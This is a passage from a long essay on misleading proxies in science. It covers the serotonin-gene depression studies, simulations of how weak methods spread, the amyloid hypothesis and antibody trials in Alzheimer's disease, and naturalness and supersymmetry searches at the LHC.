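Crude measurement can't easily explain these results. In the same data, people who reported childhood abuse had 66% higher odds of depression, so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a real influence. Border and colleagues also simulated much worse data, in which they set half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma by coin toss. Even then, their sample would almost certainly have revealed any effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of finding.

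The study had weaknesses, since it relied on adults' memories of childhood and didn't measure 5-HTTLPR directly. But Culverhouse and colleagues used data sets with direct measurements of 5-HTTLPR and got the same result. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier positive findings were false and that researchers should abandon these hypotheses.

Researchers first proposed that the short form of 5-HTTLPR raises the risk of depression, then that it does so only under stress. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 studies, reported an interaction with chronic stress but none with acute stress, so the hypothesis now requires the stress to be chronic. This latest hypothesis could be true, but adding a condition after each failure makes a hypothesis hard to refute and gives researchers more analyses to try.

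### Why weak methods spread

Statisticians had warned about small samples long before anyone studied 5-HTTLPR. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a famous complaint about low power in 1962. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) collected 44 reviews of the power of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this hadn't improved over that period.

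Smaldino and McElreath argue that university hiring favours weak methods, even if all researchers are honest. For example, newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, France's national research agency, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. If laboratories that publish more also train more new researchers, their methods spread, whether or not those methods are good at finding the truth.

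They tested this reasoning with a simulation of 100 laboratories. One hypothesis in ten is true, and each laboratory detects a true one with probability *W*. Each also puts some effort *e*, between 1 and 100, into avoiding mistakes. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

and its chance of starting a new study in any round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, because careful work takes longer. New hypotheses lead to a publication only if the result is positive. With *W* fixed at 0.8, these rules give the following results for laboratories that do no replications.

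| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | Publications per 100 rounds | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each round an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a highly productive laboratory, with small random changes. All the laboratories start with an effort of 75. Effort falls because the laboratories that happen to be less careful publish more and are copied more often, even though nobody cheats or decides to lower standards.

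Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, under conditions that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. When half of all studies were replications, effort declined more slowly but still ended near the minimum. Careful laboratories could do better on average because they were caught in fewer errors. But some careless laboratories were lucky enough not to be caught, and new laboratories copied them because they were the most productive.

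In another version, the share of replications could evolve. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and found that a coding error had spoiled this part. In the corrected version, replication took up nearly all research for a time, because every replication was publishable. But laboratories put less and less effort into these replications. Eventually careless work on new hypotheses produced so many positive results that it brought greater rewards than replication, which declined again. The original conclusion still held, although replication could increase while research got worse.

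The evidence only partly fits the model, which predicts that methods get worse, because the 44 reviews show that statistical power stayed about the same. Researchers also care about being right, and colleagues notice good work, which may limit the decline. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, included such motives in another model and found that corruption levels off at a point that depends on how strong they are and how much the proxy reveals about the real goal. That seems closer to what the reviews found, but neither model shows how much of the low power in real fields comes from competition for jobs rather than tight budgets or a poor understanding of statistics.

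### How geneticists got out

Psychiatric geneticists were able to change their methods without first reforming hiring. Cheap chips let them measure common variants across the whole genome, so they no longer had to guess which gene mattered. In a *genome-wide association study*, they test millions of variants for a link with a trait. Many research groups pool their samples, and the field shares a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million (third row of the first table). Reporting only the successes is also harder, because researchers test every variant the same way and often share the complete results.

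Border and colleagues describe a genome-wide study that compared 135,458 people with depression to 344,901 without it and identified 44 risk variants. The strongest variant raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%, which would turn a 15% risk into about 15.6%. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take about 34,100 people, even at the old 5% significance threshold. A typical candidate-gene study had a few hundred participants and almost no chance of finding it.

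We therefore know that a better approach existed, because researchers took it and could then check the old claims with far more data. But it wasn't fully available at the start. Border and colleagues accept that the favourite genes were reasonable to test in the 1990s and early 2000s, when there were no cheap genome-wide chips. The small studies that continued after large samples became available are harder to defend.

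The new approach hasn't explained depression either. Border and colleagues estimate that common variants account for 6% to 9% of the variation in depression, depending on the measure, compared with the 37% that twin studies attribute to genes. Rare variants may explain part of the gap, and twin studies may overestimate genes' influence. Genome-wide studies have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to depression, but *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes the effects as very small and spread across many biological pathways. Even a variant with a tiny effect may point to a useful drug target, but finding it doesn't reveal how it acts or whom to treat. The number of variants discovered could become a misleading proxy too, since it rises with sample size whether or not anyone understands the illness better.

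Single-gene studies may still be useful in other areas. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* (2026) defends using them to study how patients respond to drugs, where researchers can start from strong earlier evidence instead of a plausible guess.

### In defence of the significance test

Passing the 5% threshold is a much better proxy for truth when more of the ideas being tested are true. If half of the 10,000 gene-trait pairs in the first table were real, studies with 80% power would produce 4,000 true findings and 250 false ones. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared significant first reports with later meta-analyses. Within psychiatry, the meta-analyses confirmed 86.4% of first findings in cognitive and behavioural studies, but only 6.3% in genetic ones.

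Genome-wide researchers still use p-values, but with a stricter threshold and larger samples. This gave them a common rule that doesn't depend on how appealing a biological explanation is. Replacing the p-value with another statistic wouldn't necessarily have helped. If journals published only results with large estimated effects, for example, the literature would fill with small studies that overestimated their effects by chance.

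Significance is convenient for judging replications too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the large replication project described earlier, compared 13 measures of success. Its researchers could apply only one of them, statistical significance in the original direction, to all 164 papers. It gave a success rate of 49.3%, the median of the 13, and almost always agreed with the analysts' own judgement. But the other measures ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the finding that about half of the papers replicated depends partly on the chosen measure. A yes-or-no test also hides how precise a result is. A replication with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure, even though it may have found exactly the same effect as an original study with a p-value of 0.04.

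### Have reforms changed the results?

That project covered papers published between 2009 and 2018, so it can't show how well the newest reforms work. Within that period, the replication rate didn't change significantly from year to year. It ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One popular reform is *preregistration*, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. This should make it harder to try 20 analyses and report the one that worked. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. Researchers more often calculated statistical power in advance for the preregistered studies, but those studies didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

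Researchers may not be following their preregistered plans closely enough. A comparison of 300 preregistrations with the resulting publications, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found inconsistencies in how researchers measured variables and collected and analysed data. Preregistration also doesn't make journals accept negative results, so studies that find them can still go unpublished.

Results from parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy, are more encouraging. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies, compared with 46.6% of other studies published over the same period. If telepathy and similar effects don't exist, as most scientists believe, all of these significant results are false positives, and the second figure shows how often a field can report an effect when there is none. But 16% is well above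 the 5% expected by chance, and the researchers who chose to preregister may have been more careful or more sceptical to begin with.

*Registered reports* go further, because a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. A central assumption of Smaldino and McElreath's model, that a negative result on a new hypothesis earns nothing, then no longer holds. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites a study by Allen and Mehler that found far more negative results in registered reports than in the general literature. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a comparison in which reviewers rated registered reports above ordinary articles on 19 measures of rigour and quality. Neither comparison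 assigned researchers to a format at random. Researchers may choose registered reports when testing a doubtful claim, which would produce more negative results even if the format did not change how they worked.

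## Alzheimer's disease: amyloid as cause, as measure and as target

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia among older people. Patients' brains contain *plaques*, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid between the nerve cells, and *tangles* of another protein, tau, inside the cells. Amyloid has guided much of the search for a treatment since the early 1990s. The argument over it has not yet been settled, unlike the argument over 5-HTTLPR, which larger samples largely settled.

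People who argue about amyloid often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that it helps cause the disease, that removing plaque is a good proxy for helping patients, and that researchers put too much effort into studying amyloid. Amyloid could start the disease and still be hardly worth removing once symptoms appear. Researchers could also have neglected other ideas even if the amyloid drugs work.

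### Amyloid as a cause

In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the *amyloid cascade hypothesis* in *Science*. They proposed that amyloid deposits cause the tangles, nerve cell death and dementia of Alzheimer's disease. Cells make amyloid by cutting it out of a longer protein called APP, whose gene lies on chromosome 21. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of that chromosome, and nearly all of them develop amyloid plaques by middle age. In 1991 geneticists had also traced some cases of early Alzheimer's to a mutation in the APP gene.

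Later discoveries strengthened the case. *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?* (Yassine, 2026) describes mutations in three genes, APP, PSEN1 and PSEN2, that are generally enough to cause the disease in anyone who inherits one copy. All three genes encode proteins involved in making amyloid. The "Swedish" mutation increases amyloid production, the "London" mutation favours longer forms that stick together more readily, and the "Arctic" mutation makes the fragments more likely to clump. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare APP variant that reduces amyloid production and protects its carriers. It is hard to explain why changes that work in different ways all affect the risk of Alzheimer's unless amyloid plays a part.

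However, many PSEN1 and PSEN2 mutations impair the enzyme that cuts APP, and some of them reduce the total amount of amyloid. These mutations might harm nerve cells by disrupting the enzyme's other functions. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the ratio of long to short fragments matters more than the total. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 study by Gutiérrez Fernández and colleagues, in which the mutations that produced more of the long fragments brought on the disease at younger ages. A graded relation like this is better evidence than a simple link.

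These inherited cases make up less than 1% of the total. The common form of Alzheimer's begins later in life and involves a wider range of disturbances, so Yassine warns against assuming that it has the same cause just because the brain ends up looking similar. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the immune system, blood vessels and fats in the brain also play a part. The genetic evidence is still far stronger than anything the depression researchers had, but it doesn't show how to treat someone who has had plaques for 20 years.

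Attempts to stop amyloid production went badly. Semagacestat blocked one of the two enzymes that cut APP, and its maker stopped the trials in 2010 because patients taking it were declining faster than those on placebo. But the enzyme also cuts many other proteins, so the failure is weak evidence about whether amyloid causes the disease. Similarly, torcetrapib's failure was weak evidence about HDL because the drug did harm elsewhere in the body.

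### Plaque as a surrogate endpoint

Drug companies then focused on antibodies that bind to amyloid so that the brain's immune cells remove it. A scan can show within months whether plaque is disappearing, while a trial may need years to show whether patients stay independent longer. This makes plaque attractive as a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy that replaces a clinical outcome in a trial. As the HDL drugs showed, a surrogate is reliable only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on patients.

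The main clinical measure in these trials is the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. A clinician scores each of six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

Biogen tested its antibody aducanumab in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both early in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In the fuller data, the two trials had conflicting results. Patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but by 0.03 points more in ENGAGE. Yet the drug had removed 71% of the plaque in EMERGE and 59% in ENGAGE. Biogen argued that the results differed because fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough.

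The outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost unanimously rejected the evidence that aducanumab had a benefit. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, using plaque as a surrogate for benefit. This procedure, called accelerated approval, requires that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit and that the company run another trial to confirm it. According to the AMA's *Promising monoclonal antibody joins fight against Alzheimer's*, doctors rarely used aducanumab because of problems with insurance and safe administration, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. The FDA kept the surrogate, and Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026) note in *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* that its 2024 draft guidance established plaque reduction as a surrogate for efficacy. They think such measures can offer supporting evidence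 at best.

### What lecanemab and donanemab achieved

Two later antibodies slowed decline in large randomised trials of people with early Alzheimer's.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average decline on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
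| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |
| Signs of bleeding on scans, drug and placebo | 17.3% and 9.0% | 31.4% and 13.6% |

If decline is steady, each drug delayed it by about five months over the year and a half. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but some became seriously ill. The investigators judged three deaths in the donanemab group and one in the placebo group to be related to treatment. The FDA requires its most serious kind of warning on these drugs (MindSite News, *Photoshopped Images, Scientific Fraud Derail Quest for Alzheimer's Treatments*, 2025).

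A real difference of half a point may still be too small to matter to patients. Andrews and colleagues (2019) estimated that a decline becomes clinically meaningful at about 1 point for a patient with mild cognitive impairment and about 1.6 points for one with mild dementia. The average benefit of both drugs is below these thresholds. But a threshold for change in one person doesn't directly apply to a difference between two averages, because an average benefit of 0.45 points may include some patients who benefited much more and others who didn't benefit at all.

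### Does removing more plaque help more?

If plaque is a good surrogate, drugs that remove more of it should help patients more. This seems broadly true across trials. Pang, Brothers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies* that antibodies that brought a high proportion of patients below the usual threshold for a positive scan had clinical benefits, while those that did so for a smaller proportion failed.

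Lecanemab and donanemab allow a rough estimate of how much patients benefit from plaque removal. Researchers measure plaque in *centiloids*, with 0 for a typical healthy young brain and 100 for a typical patient with Alzheimer's. Lecanemab lowered the average by about 59 centiloids compared with placebo. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* gives a reduction of 87, from a starting point of 107, for the donanemab patients with less tau, who benefited by 0.67 points. Both results work out at nearly 0.08 points for every 10 centiloids removed. At that rate, removing the last 20 centiloids would add only about 0.15 points in a trial of the same length. If this estimate is right, drugs that remove more plaque from the same kind of patient would add little benefit. To achieve more, companies would need to treat people earlier or for longer, or combine plaque removal with something else.

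The estimate assumes that all the benefit comes from removing plaque, and it leaves out ENGAGE, where patients lost plaque without benefiting. An earlier *BMJ* meta-analysis of 14 trials relied on their random assignment, so that differences between patients couldn't produce a false link. According to an article in The Pharmaceutical Journal, the meta-analysis concluded that lowering amyloid alone "is unlikely to substantially slow cognitive decline", though it came before the large lecanemab and donanemab trials. In the same article, Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, suggests that plaques may be "basically just tombstones" marking where nerve cells have died.

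Comparisons between patients within a trial are less trustworthy, though they look more impressive. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) describes an analysis that divided 1,582 people in the donanemab trial into ten groups by the lowest plaque level they reached. Plaque accounted for 87% of the variation in decline between the groups. But averaging over about 158 people per group removes most of the differences between individuals. Even if plaque accounted for only about 2% of the variation in decline between individual patients (a correlation of 0.15), it would typically account for nearly 80% of the variation between the groups.

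Patients who clear their plaque also differ from other patients before treatment. Pang and colleagues studied 450 people on aducanumab. The 112 who had cleared their plaque by week 78 declined less than the rest, but they had started with less plaque (a median of 67 centiloids, compared with 97), and 48% of them lacked the main genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's, compared with 20% of the rest. Pang and colleagues, most of whom work for Biogen, call their analysis exploratory.

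An autopsy allows researchers to compare regions of the same brain. Penn Today's *Amyloid removal may reduce tau buildup and neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's disease* reports that a trial participant had little tau in the regions where treatment had cleared the amyloid, and more damage nearby where amyloid remained. Dementia Researcher's *Amyloid Clearance Linked to Less Tau in Aducanumab Autopsy* (2026) adds that tau was low only where the amyloid had gone from the deep layers of the cortex. The cascade hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the cleared regions may have been healthier to begin with, and the evidence comes from only one patient.

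### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026 Nonino and colleagues published a systematic review with Cochrane, an organisation known for strict summaries of medical evidence. They searched for every trial that compared an anti-amyloid antibody with placebo in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's, and found 17, with 20,342 participants in total. The drugs' manufacturers had funded all 17 trials. The reviewers combined the results at 18 months and rated their confidence in each combined result.

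Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* found that the antibodies probably make little or no difference to memory and thinking (13 trials, 9,895 people) and may make little or no difference to the severity of dementia (9 trials, 8,053 people). One trial suggested a small improvement in complex tasks such as shopping and managing money. Brain swelling affected 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 in 1,000 on placebo, but deaths didn't increase. The reviewers called the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" and the effect on daily functioning "small at best", and recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

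The Alzheimer's Society (2026), a British charity, replied that 15 of the 17 trials had failed or stopped early, and that the reviewers had pooled seven drugs that work differently. The charity's experts defend only two of the seven, lecanemab and donanemab. Pooling can hide an effect. Suppose that in nine trials of equal size, the drugs slow decline by 0.45 points in one trial, 0.70 points in another and not at all in the other seven. The average is 0.13 points, which doesn't match the result of any trial. Ross Dunne of the University of Manchester, whom the charity quotes, makes the more specific objection that some of the older antibodies couldn't reduce amyloid in the brain at all. Trials of those drugs can't show whether removing amyloid helps.

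Luck is unlikely to explain the success of the two drugs that worked, even though singling them out after the fact carries that risk, because both trials were large and their results were far beyond the usual threshold for significance. These drugs also remove most of the plaque, which is a reason to separate them that doesn't depend on their clinical results.

Dunne's other objection is weaker. Five of the trials didn't require a test to confirm that patients had Alzheimer's, and about a quarter of the participants in those trials turned out not to have it. If a drug helps only people with the disease, including the others would shrink a benefit of 0.45 points to about 0.34, which isn't enough to make a large effect look trivial.

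The critics are therefore right that the pooled average is a poor guide to the effects of lecanemab or donanemab. But even in the two drugs' own trials, the benefit was only 0.45 and 0.70 points respectively, so the dispute is largely about whether a delay of five months is worth regular infusions and a risk of brain swelling. Patients may reasonably disagree about that. A small benefit at 18 months could grow later, so its size doesn't justify the reviewers' advice to researchers.

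### Does the benefit grow?

Hazan and colleagues regard a *delayed-start trial*, in which the placebo group later switches to the drug, as the best test of whether a drug changes the course of the disease. Suppose patients on placebo decline by 1.2 points a year, and treated patients are 0.45 points ahead after 18 months. If the drug has slowed decline to 0.9 points a year, the late starters stay 0.45 points behind once everyone takes it, because both groups then decline at the same rate. If the drug only gives each patient a single lift of 0.45 points, the late starters catch up as soon as they take it. For the test to work, patients and doctors must not know who started early, and the investigators must decide in advance how much of the gap has to remain.

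After the first 18 months of the lecanemab trial, everyone who continued could take the drug and knew they were taking it, so the company estimated its long-term effect by comparing them with people in separate observational studies. HMP Global Learning Network reports an advantage of 1.01 points after three years and 1.75 after four over an American group called ADNI. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reports a gap of 2.05 points after five years.

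If the gap had kept growing at the pace of the placebo-controlled period, it would have been 0.90 points after three years, 1.20 after four and 1.50 after five. The benefit may really have accelerated, since untreated patients tend to decline faster as the disease advances. But patients who are doing badly also tend to leave long studies, which makes those who remain look better. The choice of comparison group also matters. Against a second group, BioFINDER, the advantage after three years was 1.40 points instead of 1.01, a difference nearly as large as the whole benefit in the randomised trial.

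Hazan and colleagues cite another drug, hydromethylthionine, as a warning. It failed in a randomised trial but appeared to work when researchers compared the treated patients with participants in ADNI. Schneider, Kennedy and Cutter (2026) complain in *Caution in interpreting disease-modification claims with lecanemab* that the published claims that late starters fail to catch up rest almost entirely on graphs, without the underlying numbers.

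Donanemab's makers also report that patients who started the drug early kept an advantage. According to *Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population*, these patients were 29% less likely than late starters to have progressed to the next stage of the disease after 154 weeks. That figure includes the first 76 weeks, when the late starters were still on placebo, so it doesn't show that the drug's benefit lasts.

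### Treating people before they have symptoms

Plaques begin to form some 15 to 20 years before symptoms, so trials in patients may start too late. Researchers can test this in families with the inherited form, where they know who will become ill and roughly when. In one such study, the antibody gantenerumab lowered amyloid but did not meet the trial's main goal, and some participants continued in an extension without a placebo group. Clinical Trials Arena reports that among 22 people who had no symptoms at the start and took the drug for an average of eight years, the risk of developing symptoms fell by about half. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 73% reduction to a 3% increase.

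Blum notes that shorter treatment or partial removal brought no measurable benefit, which may mean that only long and nearly complete removal works. As trials failed, defenders of the amyloid hypothesis added conditions. A drug had to remove plaque, then remove most of it, then do so early. Supporters of 5-HTTLPR did something similar, but the amyloid researchers' conditions follow from what they already believed about the order of events in the disease, and trials such as AHEAD, which gives lecanemab to people with amyloid but no symptoms, can test them.

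### Did the field neglect other ideas?

The evidence for lock-in is mostly testimony. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the news site STAT. They said believers in amyloid had kept rivals out of leading journals, grants, university posts and conference programmes. So many similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but unsuccessful applicants in any field can make such complaints, and reviewers reject bad ideas as well as good ones.

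Critics also point to a 2006 paper in *Nature*, in which Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported that a specific cluster of amyloid impaired memory in rats. The paper appeared after early drugs had failed and when, according to MindSite News, many people were losing confidence in the hypothesis. *Nature* retracted it in 2024 because of manipulated images. The paper may have attracted money and attention to amyloid, but little of the scientific case depended on it. Geneticists had already found the mutations in the 1990s, and Yassine traces lecanemab to the discovery of the Arctic mutation, published in 2001.

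Counts of clinical trials show that the field has tested many ideas besides amyloid. Liu and colleagues (2019) found that about 22% of trials up to that year tested the amyloid hypothesis, the largest share. The 2025 edition of an annual survey by Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues listed 138 drugs in 182 trials, aimed at 15 disease processes. In *25 Years of Alzheimer's Clinical Trials*, Aggarwal (2026) recalls trials of anti-inflammatory treatments, vitamins and ways to protect nerve cells. However, these counts give a small pilot study the same weight as a trial with 1,800 patients, and the 17 trials in the Cochrane review averaged nearly 1,200 participants. The counts also leave out laboratory grants, where much of the alleged bias occurred.

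Some alternatives have now had proper trials. Several of Begley's scientists suspected infections, and in 2025 researchers reported that an antiviral drug had failed to slow decline in 120 patients who carried herpes viruses. Later that year semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, failed in two trials with about 3,800 patients. Supporters of these ideas can also say that treatment came too late. But critics need an alternative that works to show that concentrating on amyloid deprived patients of a better treatment.

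### A drug that lowers tau

Tau is now the most promising candidate. BioWorld (2026) notes that it tracks cognitive decline much more closely than amyloid does. In July 2026 researchers presented results for diranersen, a twice-yearly injection that reduces tau production. Mackenzie (2026) reports that the drug lowered tau in the brain and slowed some memory loss.

The trial missed its main goal. Surprisingly, larger doses didn't work better, and the 60-milligram dose gave the best results. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that patients on this dose had declined 26% less than the placebo group after 76 weeks. After 96 weeks the difference was 38%, or 1.09 points. By then the placebo group had stopped taking placebo, and some of its members had received a dose of the drug.

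A gap of 1.09 points is larger than either amyloid antibody achieved in its randomised trial, but it comes from the best of several doses. If lowering tau helps, researchers need to explain why a larger dose doesn't help more. Reducing tau below some level may be useless or harmful, or the result for the best dose may be partly chance. Tau could also be another misleading proxy, like HDL. A larger trial with a placebo group throughout should show which explanation is right.

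### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that plaque removal was the wrong approach would come from randomised trials in people without symptoms. If antibodies kept their brains clear of plaque for many years but they developed dementia as often as people on placebo, treating earlier would no longer be a plausible remedy. Amyloid might still be a cause, perhaps through small clusters that scans don't detect. To show that the field had chosen the wrong approach rather than a difficult one, another approach would also have to do much better. A tau drug that slowed decline several times as much as lecanemab, in patients who still had their plaques, would be strong evidence. Critics would then have to show that researchers could have developed it much sooner, as some historians argue they could have done with the bacterial explanation of ulcers.

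If early treatment delays symptoms by years, and patients who start later in blinded trials never catch up with those who started earlier, then amyloid was a good target and the field was slow to learn when to treat and how much plaque to remove.

It is also possible that amyloid starts the damage and tau continues it, so that patients would benefit much more from removing both than from removing either alone. This would resemble the three-choice field described earlier, where the changes helped only when made together. Researchers who tested one drug at a time would keep finding small effects and might abandon both drugs. They could test this possibility by randomly assigning patients to an amyloid drug, a tau drug, both or neither.

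## Fundamental physics: elegance as a guide when experiments cannot decide

Alzheimer's researchers can design trials that would show whether removing plaque was a mistake. Physicists who want a theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics have a harder problem, because the effects that would decide between their theories should become strong only at about 10¹⁹ GeV. (Particle physicists use the GeV for both energy and mass, and a proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) The most powerful collider ever built, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, reaches 13,600 GeV, about a million billion times too low. Theorists therefore judge ideas partly by proxies, such as a theory's elegance and whether its numbers look natural.

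### A cancellation to thirty digits

Roughly speaking, a theory is *natural* if its numbers don't have to be set with extreme precision to produce the world we see. The best-known naturalness problem concerns the Higgs boson, which physicists at the LHC discovered in 2012. Its mass is 125 GeV. In quantum theory, the square of this mass is the sum of a starting value, which the theory leaves open, and a correction from the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles. The correction grows with the square of the highest energy at which the theory still holds.

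The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. If it holds up to the energies where gravity matters, the correction is more than 10³⁰ times too large, as Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, explain. The starting value then has to cancel almost all of it. If the measured result counts as 1, the sum looks like this:

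1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,001 − 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 = 1

Nothing in the Standard Model explains why two apparently unrelated numbers should agree so closely. *Supersymmetry* offers an explanation by giving every known particle a partner whose effect on the Higgs mass has the opposite sign, so most of the correction cancels automatically. The remainder grows with the partners' masses. If these are near 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), the remainder is about as large as the measured value, and *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) shows that hardly any further cancellation is needed. At 10 TeV, the remainder would be about 100 times larger. According to *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), many physicists start to worry when numbers have to cancel to one part in 100 or 1,000. They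 therefore had reason to expect new particles at the LHC rather than at far higher energies.

One weakness of the argument is that only the sum can be measured, and the size of each part depends on how one does the calculation. In one common method, the troublesome correction is zero. Defenders have a stronger version, in which very heavy particles that interact with the Higgs boson would shift its mass whatever method one used, but nobody has found such particles. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raises the more basic objection that we cannot call a cancellation improbable without knowing how probable the other possible values were, and we have only one universe to look at. She also points out in *Screams for Explanation* (2018) that the Standard Model makes excellent predictions despite the supposed problem.

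### Why physicists trusted these proxies

Naturalness had worked before. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the small size of a similar correction to estimate that the charm quark, then undiscovered, had a mass of about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found evidence of it that year, at about that mass. Mathematical beauty had also been a successful guide. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron, which physicists still admire for its elegance, led him to predict the positron, discovered in 1932.

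Elegance and naturalness also sometimes failed as guides. An elegant 1974 theory that unified three forces predicted that protons decay at a rate that experiments ruled out in the 1980s. The energy of empty space is far smaller than naturalness suggests, and no one has found new particles that explain why. But a theorist can judge whether a model is natural or elegant without waiting decades for a collider, so these proxies remained useful for deciding what to work on.

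In August 2011, Mättig and Stöltzner surveyed about 15,000 particle physicists on what guided their preferences among theories beyond the Standard Model. Of the theorists who replied, 59% put elegance, naturalness or simplicity first. Fewer than 10% chose a better fit to the data, and fewer than 10% chose specific predictions. Only about a tenth of the physicists replied, so the percentages are rough.

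The field was less united than popular accounts suggest. Supersymmetry was the favourite explanation for any new physics the LHC might find, but only 23% of theorists chose it, while 28% predicted something totally unexpected. Supersymmetric models weren't always elegant. In *From "Not Wrong" to (Maybe) Right*, Frank Wilczek recalls a colleague arriving each day with an even more complicated model that fixed the previous day's flaw. When they wrote up the work, he was somewhat embarrassed by how arbitrary it was. He adds that physicists don't easily give up a symmetry that might unify physics, because such symmetries are hard to find.

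### What the collider has ruled out

The LHC hasn't found any supersymmetric partners. Theorists had expected them to have masses of about 1 TeV or less, within reach of the collider's first runs (Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi, *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, 2025). *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review from one of the two largest LHC experiments, reports that searches ruled out gluinos, the partners of the particles that hold quarks together, at masses up to 2.35 TeV. In November 2026 the same experiment published *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (2026), which again reported no sign of new particles.

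These limits apply when the partners decay in ways that are easy to detect. If a partner is only slightly heavier than the particle it decays into, the decay leaves little energy for the detectors to pick up. *A general search for supersymmetric particles in scenarios with compressed mass spectra* (2025) gives the limits for such cases.

| Supersymmetric partners | Highest mass ruled out, easy cases | Highest mass ruled out, nearly equal masses |
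|---|---|---|
| Of the top quark | 1.45 TeV | 0.78 TeV |
| Of the W, Z, photon and Higgs | 1.23 TeV | 0.325 TeV |
| Of the electron and muon | 0.70 TeV | 0.275 TeV |

Progress has become slow. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026), from the other large experiment, added newer data at slightly higher energy and raised its lower limit on the mass of the top quark's partner by about 100 GeV, to 1.06 TeV for the type of decay it studied. Searches have also found no evidence for theories with extra dimensions of space, another proposed solution to the Higgs problem. *Search for new particles decaying into top quark-antiquark pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2026) rules out masses from 0.5 to 5.5 TeV for one of the particles these theories predict.

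The LHC has not refuted supersymmetry. The published limits usually assume only two or three new particles with simple decays. Constantin and colleagues describe a fuller model with 19 adjustable numbers, in which some versions with gluinos of 1 TeV and top-quark partners of 0.4 TeV have not been ruled out. The usual versions of supersymmetry also made one successful prediction, that the Higgs mass would be below about 130 GeV. But in the simplest version, a Higgs mass as high as 125 GeV requires the top quark's partners either to average at least 3 TeV or to mix unusually strongly, which conflicts with the original argument from naturalness.

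Some theorists responded by revising the measure of naturalness. An early proposal allowed a cancellation to one part in ten. A newer measure, with a limit of about one part in 30, allows most partners to have masses of several TeV. Only the partners of the Higgs boson must be light, with an upper bound between 200 and 400 GeV, and the LHC could easily have missed them. The revision came after a failure, but it specifies a mass range that experiments can search. CERN shut down the LHC in June 2026 to upgrade it. Boyle (2026), in *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade*, reports that the new version is due in 2030, with up to ten times the luminosity, which means many more collisions. Its energy will hardly increase, but the extra collisions will make rare events easier to find, so it should be able to test much, but not all, of that mass range.

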